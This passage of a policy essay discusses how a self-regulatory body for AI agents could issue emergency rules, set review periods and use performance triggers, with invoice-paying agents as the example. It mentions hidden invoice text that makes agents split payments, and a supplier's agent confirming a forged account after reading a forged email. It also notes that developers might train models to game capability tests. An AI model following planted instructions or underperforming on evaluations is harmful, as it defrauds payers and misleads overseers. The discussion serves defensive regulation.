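If an alert isn't enough, the SRO could issue an emergency rule. The U.S. Code lets an SRO's rule change take effect without the usual wait if the SEC considers this necessary to protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, or safeguard money. Suppose criminals discover on Monday that hidden text in an invoice makes agents split a large payment into several small ones. The SRO could send an alert on Tuesday and, with the agency's permission, start requiring approval for repeated payments to the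 same supplier on Thursday. The rule might delay many honest payments, because nobody would have had time to point out that some suppliers legitimately send ten invoices a day.

Emergency rules should therefore expire, perhaps after 90 days. The SRO could replace an emergency rule with a permanent one in that time if the agency decided within 45 days of publication. But if the agency took 240 days, as the SEC can, the emergency rule would lapse about five months before the decision. The law could allow one extension while the agency was considering the permanent rule.

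Hoefer suggests a much longer period, with any mandatory SRO for AI expiring after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. This would give lawmakers a chance to end an SRO that had become a cartel. However, a useful SRO would also disappear if Congress was deadlocked, and companies might put off spending on supervision as the date approached. Five years is also much too long for a list of planted errors.

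A compulsory review is safer because the old requirement stays in force until somebody changes it. According to Utility Dive, the third cold weather standard requires power plant owners to review their exemptions at least every 36 months instead of every five years, partly so that they consider new technology. An SRO for AI agents could review its sample sizes once a year, though the reviews would take some staff time even when nothing needed to change.

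The supervising agency can also set deadlines for the SRO. In 2024, NERC's board twice used a special power to finish standards that FERC had ordered, after the usual process failed to produce a consensus. The board had held that power for more than a decade without using it. A deadline can therefore break a deadlock, but it leaves less time to find mistakes. Curry's *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* reports that some utilities have the same worry about NERC's latest reform, which would replace its large voting pools with a body of about 24 members.

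The SRO could write some rule changes in advance and tie them to a measurement. Thomas would initially define a frontier developer by the amount of computation it uses to train a model, and let the supervising agency replace this later with a test of the model's capabilities. A rule for supervising agents could require extra controls once an agent's time horizon passed a certain length. But a 40-hour trigger would be useless while METR can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Developers might also train their models to do well or badly on the test, whichever helped them.

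A trigger based on the company's own results would work better, because nobody would have to predict how capable the next model would be. For example, if reviewers caught fewer than 80 percent of false requests after the company changed its agent's model, the software could block payments to new accounts until the company fixed the problem. As with the supervisor's test, the SRO should write the false requests itself.

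### What would last in the sample rule

Most of the duties in the sample rule for invoice agents could stay the same for years, while some of the details would need frequent revision:

| Part | What could last | What would need revision |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers agents that can send payments or change where they go | How it applies when one agent gives orders to another |
| Named supervisor | One employee is responsible and can stop the agent | How many agents she can supervise |
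| Permission limits | Software enforces limits that the agent can't change | The amounts |
| Actions needing approval | A person approves payments to new accounts | How she confirms an account |
| Stop control | The supervisor can halt all payments | The one-minute limit |
| Sample review | Someone checks a random sample | The 1 percent figure |
| Testing | The company tests the limits, the stop control and its reviewers | The planted errors |

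The method of confirming an account could go out of date quickly. The clerk now calls a number that was on file before the invoice arrived. If the supplier starts using an AI agent to answer its phone, that agent might confirm a forged account because it has read the same forged email. The annex would then have to require confirmation from a person at the supplier or a record that its agent can't change.

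The sample size may need to grow as agents improve. If mistakes fell from one action in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the bank in the earlier example would have to check about 30,000 actions instead of 3,000 to have the same chance of finding one. The bank might reasonably decide that such rare mistakes don't justify so much work, unless each one could be very expensive.

The one-minute limit on stopping the agent could become too long, because a faster agent might reach its daily payment limit before the supervisor could react. Requiring a stop control would still make sense, but the manufacturer would depend mainly on the software that enforces the daily payment limit.
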